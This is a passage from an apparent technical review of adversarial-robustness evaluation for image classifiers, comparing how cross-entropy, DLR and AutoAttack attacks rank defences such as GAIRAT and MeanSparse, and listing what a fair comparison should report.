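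RobustBench matches the reference column for YOPO and fast adversarial training, but it lists 41.44% for MMA training where the column has 39.76%. The two sources also list different clean accuracies (84.36% and 83.28%) and different sizes for the MMA network, so they may describe different networks. MMA training ranks last of the three methods with either figure.

One ImageNet entry looks like a copying mistake. Yu and colleagues print a reference accuracy of 18.95% for a ResNet-18 with a clean accuracy of 52.92%. Croce and colleagues list 25.32% for the network with that clean accuracy, and 18.95% for a CIFAR-100 network that appears a few rows higher in the other table. With the corrected figure, the MIFPE result is within 0.4 points of the reference instead of 6.8 points away.

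### Counting the reversals

Cross-entropy fails badly on only a few of the 15 networks in that comparison. Croce and Hein tested a wider range of published defences, and their results for 24 CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 give 276 pairs to compare. The table shows how many of these pairs each version of Auto-PGD orders differently from the full AutoAttack suite.

| Auto-PGD loss | Pairs in a different order | Share |
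|---|---|---|
| Untargeted cross-entropy, one run | 115 | 42% |
| Untargeted DLR, five random starts | 32 | 12% |
| Targeted DLR, nine targets | 3 | 1% |

Cross-entropy ranked the pairs in this set only slightly better than chance, which would get about half of them wrong. The four networks with the highest accuracy under cross-entropy all had less than 37% under the full suite, and one had 0%. In one pair, under cross-entropy, a network trained on interpolated adversarial examples had higher accuracy than a network trained with extra unlabelled images (71.40% to 61.74%), but under the full suite it had lower accuracy (36.45% to 59.53%).

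Seven networks account for 108 of the 115 reversals. Cross-entropy overstated the robustness of each of these networks by more than 13 points compared with the suite, and that of each of the other 17 by less than 9. A reader can't identify the seven from the cross-entropy results alone, because a very high score may mean a strong defence or a failed attack.

The comparison somewhat favours targeted DLR, because it is one of the four attacks in the suite. It also favours untargeted DLR over cross-entropy, because untargeted DLR had more starts. Neither advantage is likely to explain a difference between 1% and 42%.

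### The error also depends on the data

Al-Najjar and Jelasity attacked networks with the same design and training method on four data sets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers), using a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Data | Classes | Cross-entropy | Untargeted DLR | Targeted DLR | Cross-entropy minus targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 70.28% | 68.23% | 67.29% | 3.0 |
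| SVHN | 10 | 68.27% | 66.21% | 64.02% | 4.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 44.06% | 39.59% | 38.81% | 5.3 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 37.43% | 32.52% | 31.28% | 6.2 |

The last column is a lower bound on the error of cross-entropy, because the targeted attack may miss adversarial examples too. The gap is twice as large on TinyImageNet as on CIFAR-10. As a share of the accuracy that remains under the targeted attack, it is about 20% on TinyImageNet and 4% on CIFAR-10.

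The number of classes probably explains part of this, since more classes widen the range of cross-entropy values at which an input could be classified either correctly or incorrectly. It can't explain all of it, because SVHN and CIFAR-10 both have ten classes. The pattern is different for untargeted DLR, whose gap to the targeted attack is largest on SVHN (2.2 points) and smallest on CIFAR-100 (0.8 points).

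Within one data set, the error barely changed with the size of the network. On CIFAR-10, a much larger network of the same family had 73.48% accuracy under cross-entropy and 70.73% under the targeted attack. The gap was 2.75 points, compared with 2.99 for the smaller network. The larger network was about 3 points more robust under either attack.

The danger is greater when a paper compares results from different attacks. Suppose a developer tests a new TinyImageNet defence with a cross-entropy attack and compares the result with a baseline's published accuracy under AutoAttack. If both defences are equally robust and behave like the network in the table, the new one will appear about 6 points better. On CIFAR-10 the same mistake would produce an apparent gain of only 3 points, so the method would also seem to help more on harder data.

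### GAIRAT

Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT) is a defence from 2021 that gives more weight to the training pictures closest to an error. It counts how many PGD steps it takes to change the label of each picture, and minimises

the average over pictures of w(i) × cross-entropy of the adversarial version of picture i

The weight w(i) is larger for images that are misclassified after fewer attack steps, and the weights average 1. GAIRAT's reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 53.76% under 20 steps of PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.031, compared with 46.73% for standard adversarial training.

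Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, retrained the network and repeated the attack, except that they multiplied the logits by a constant before computing the cross-entropy. The multiplication affects only the attacker's gradient. They tried constants from 0.01 to 100, and 10 worked best against GAIRAT. Their comparison also includes friendly adversarial training, which trains on milder adversarial examples. The last column gives the lowest accuracy across these two tests and a longer attack, with 40 steps and five random starts, on the original or multiplied logits.

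| Training | 20 steps, original logits | 20 steps, logits × 10 | Lowest of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 46.73% | 52.61% | 46.08% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 46.79% | 68.63% | 45.80% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% | 43.27% |

GAIRAT falls from first place to last, but the second column is no fairer than the first. Multiplying every network's logits by 10 would put friendly adversarial training first, 16 points ahead of the standard method, only because the scaling greatly weakens the attack on that network. If each network is judged by its lowest figure, the three are within 3 points of each other, with GAIRAT last.

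Hitaj and colleagues attribute the effect to stronger gradients. That explanation is doubtful, because PGD with signed steps ignores the overall size of the gradient, and larger logits make underflow more likely. A change in the gradient's direction is a more plausible explanation. If GAIRAT's logits lie close together, maximising cross-entropy raises the logits of all the wrong classes, while multiplying the logits by 10 makes the attack mainly raise the largest wrong-class logit.

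Hitaj and colleagues report that 200 finer steps on the original logits hardly lowered GAIRAT's accuracy, so more steps did not reveal the problem. They did not run AutoAttack on this network, but RobustBench lists AutoAttack results for a GAIRAT network trained with extra images, which has 59.64% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.031. An earlier method with the same network design, also trained with extra images, has 59.53% at the slightly larger budget of 8/255. That version of GAIRAT therefore has real robustness, but almost no lead over the earlier method.

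### Testing a defence with the loss it was trained on

GAIRAT's developers trained against PGD on cross-entropy and then tested with PGD on cross-entropy. This is common practice, and it can bias a comparison. During training, the network never meets the true maximum of the loss within the budget, only the highest value that the attack finds:

loss found by the attack = true maximum − shortfall of the attack

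Training lowers the left side. It can do so by lowering the true maximum, which makes the network more robust, or by increasing the shortfall, which makes the attack worse. A test that uses the same loss and the same kind of search as training gives the same score for either.

The bias does not always appear. Standard and friendly adversarial training also used cross-entropy throughout, but Hitaj and colleagues found that the resulting networks had their lowest accuracy under attack when the logits kept the scale used in training. For those networks, the loss that matched training gave the most accurate estimate of robustness.

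A defence can also look more robust than it is when the attack uses a different loss from the one used in training. One CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's study was trained on a replacement for softmax cross-entropy. Under Auto-PGD with ordinary cross-entropy, it kept 57.07% accuracy, compared with 57.00% for a conventional adversarially trained network. The full suite of attacks reduced its accuracy to 43.48%, about 10 points below the conventional network's 53.42%.

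The choice of attack loss matters when a new defence introduces its own training loss. If the evaluator attacks every network with that loss, the new defence has been trained to resist it, and it may work poorly against the baselines. Cross-entropy may work poorly against the new network because of the outputs that network produces. It is safer to attack every network with both losses and at least one that no training method used, and to count an image as broken if any attack succeeds.

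### Rankings under longer attacks

Two studies from 2026 examine what an attack's progress can show about its result. They vary the attack's length or the perturbation budget instead of the loss, but they raise the same question of whether the error is equal across models.

*Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 10 steps of PGD with 200 at a fixed perturbation limit. ("Budget" in the title means the amount of computation, not ε.) It tests 42 pretrained vision networks, each with a newly trained final layer for 100 ImageNet classes. Of the images ViT-B/16 classified correctly before the attack, it still classified 60.1% correctly after 10 steps but only 8.4% after 200. For DINO ViT-S/16, the figure was only 2.0 points lower after 200 steps than after 10.

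Networks lost anywhere from almost nothing to more than 50 points after the first 10 steps, and their survival at step 10 did not predict how much (rank correlation −0.006, where 0 means no relation). Ranking networks by their 10-step scores can therefore put them in the wrong order.

Running the longer attack on everything is expensive. It raised the computing time from 2.15 to 41.03 GPU-hours. Huang and colleagues therefore looked for a warning sign in the short attack and found one that they call drift:

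drift = (margin lost after 10 steps − margin lost after one full-size step) / margin loss predicted from the first gradient

Here the margin is the true class's lead over its nearest rival on the unaltered picture. If the first gradient predicts a loss of 2 points, one step achieves 1.5 and ten steps achieve 2.5, the drift is 0.5. A high drift means the attack kept finding better directions after its first one, so it may not have finished. A network's median drift had a rank correlation of 0.811 with its later losses. Seventeen networks lost at least 20 points. Choosing 11 networks for the longer attack by highest drift would have caught 11 of these, while choosing 11 by highest survival would have caught 5.

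Most of these networks had no adversarial training, and the perturbations were very small. Four robust networks in the same study lost no further accuracy when the attack went from 10 to 200 steps. This fits the CIFAR-10 results above, where a moderately weak attack usually ranks adversarially trained networks correctly. It does not show that a short attack would be enough for such networks at the perturbation sizes evaluators normally use.

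Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of PGD on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale images of clothing. Two of the networks were trained on adversarial examples, one with a budget of 0.1 and the other with 0.2. After 20 steps, their average cross-entropies were similar, at 0.388 and 0.440. But at a budget of 0.2, their robust accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24%.

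The contrast is less striking than it looks because Durgule recorded the losses at a budget of 0.1, where the two networks had similar robust accuracies (72.98% and 75.26%) and similar losses would be expected. The results for gradient direction are more informative because they show that a smooth attack path is not a sign of a robust network. Gradients at successive steps agreed much better on the network trained at 0.1, the less robust one, with an early similarity of 0.76 against 0.20 for the other network (1 means the same direction).

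Durgule found that the number of steps before the label changed separated the networks most clearly. This is partly true by definition, because robust accuracy counts the pictures whose label never changes. All these figures come from networks trained and tested with 20-step PGD on cross-entropy, so they could have the bias described above.

### What a fair comparison must hold equal

Every defence has to be evaluated under the same threat model, with the same attack goal, norm, perturbation budget and test images. If any of these differs, the figures estimate different quantities, and a better attack cannot make them comparable.

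Running the same attack on every network does not test them all equally, as multiplying every network's logits by 10 shows. Every defence should face the same minimum set of attacks, including targeted runs and more than one loss. The evaluator should then adapt the attack to any defence that needs it. Croce and colleagues reduce the need for adaptation on RobustBench by accepting only defences that have useful gradients, make no random choices and run no optimisation when classifying an image. These restrictions probably also make AutoAttack's error more even across the ranked defences.

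Even so, adapting the attack to the defence has changed which network ranks first on CIFAR-10. MeanSparse, which adds an operation to a trained network to suppress small internal values, had 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, ahead of a network with 73.71%. Auto-PGD with BPDA, which replaces a step's unusable gradient with a usable one, reduced MeanSparse's accuracy to 73.10% and put it second. On CIFAR-100, according to RobustBench, the same kind of attack reduced a MeanSparse network's accuracy from 44.78% to 42.25%, just behind another network at 42.66%.

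A comparison should disclose at least the following for each attack:

- the goal, and whether the score counts any error or only target hits;
- the norm and the perturbation budget;
- the loss, including any rescaling of the logits, and the loss used in training;
- the number of steps and the rule for their size;
- the number of random restarts;
- the number of targets and how the evaluator chose them.

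Restarts can matter as much as the loss. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of k-Winners-Take-All to 18.50%, but one run of Auto-PGD on cross-entropy together with 30 restarts of the Square attack reduced it to 7.40%.

Finally, the evaluator has to combine the attacks picture by picture, as AutoAttack does. One network in Croce and Hein's study kept 33.61% accuracy under targeted DLR and 31.19% under targeted FAB, but only 29.35% under the whole suite. Reporting only the best single attack would have overstated that network's robust accuracy by 1.8 points, though the gap was less than 0.1 points for several others. Publishing which pictures survived, along with the percentage, lets a later evaluator add a new attack without repeating the old ones.
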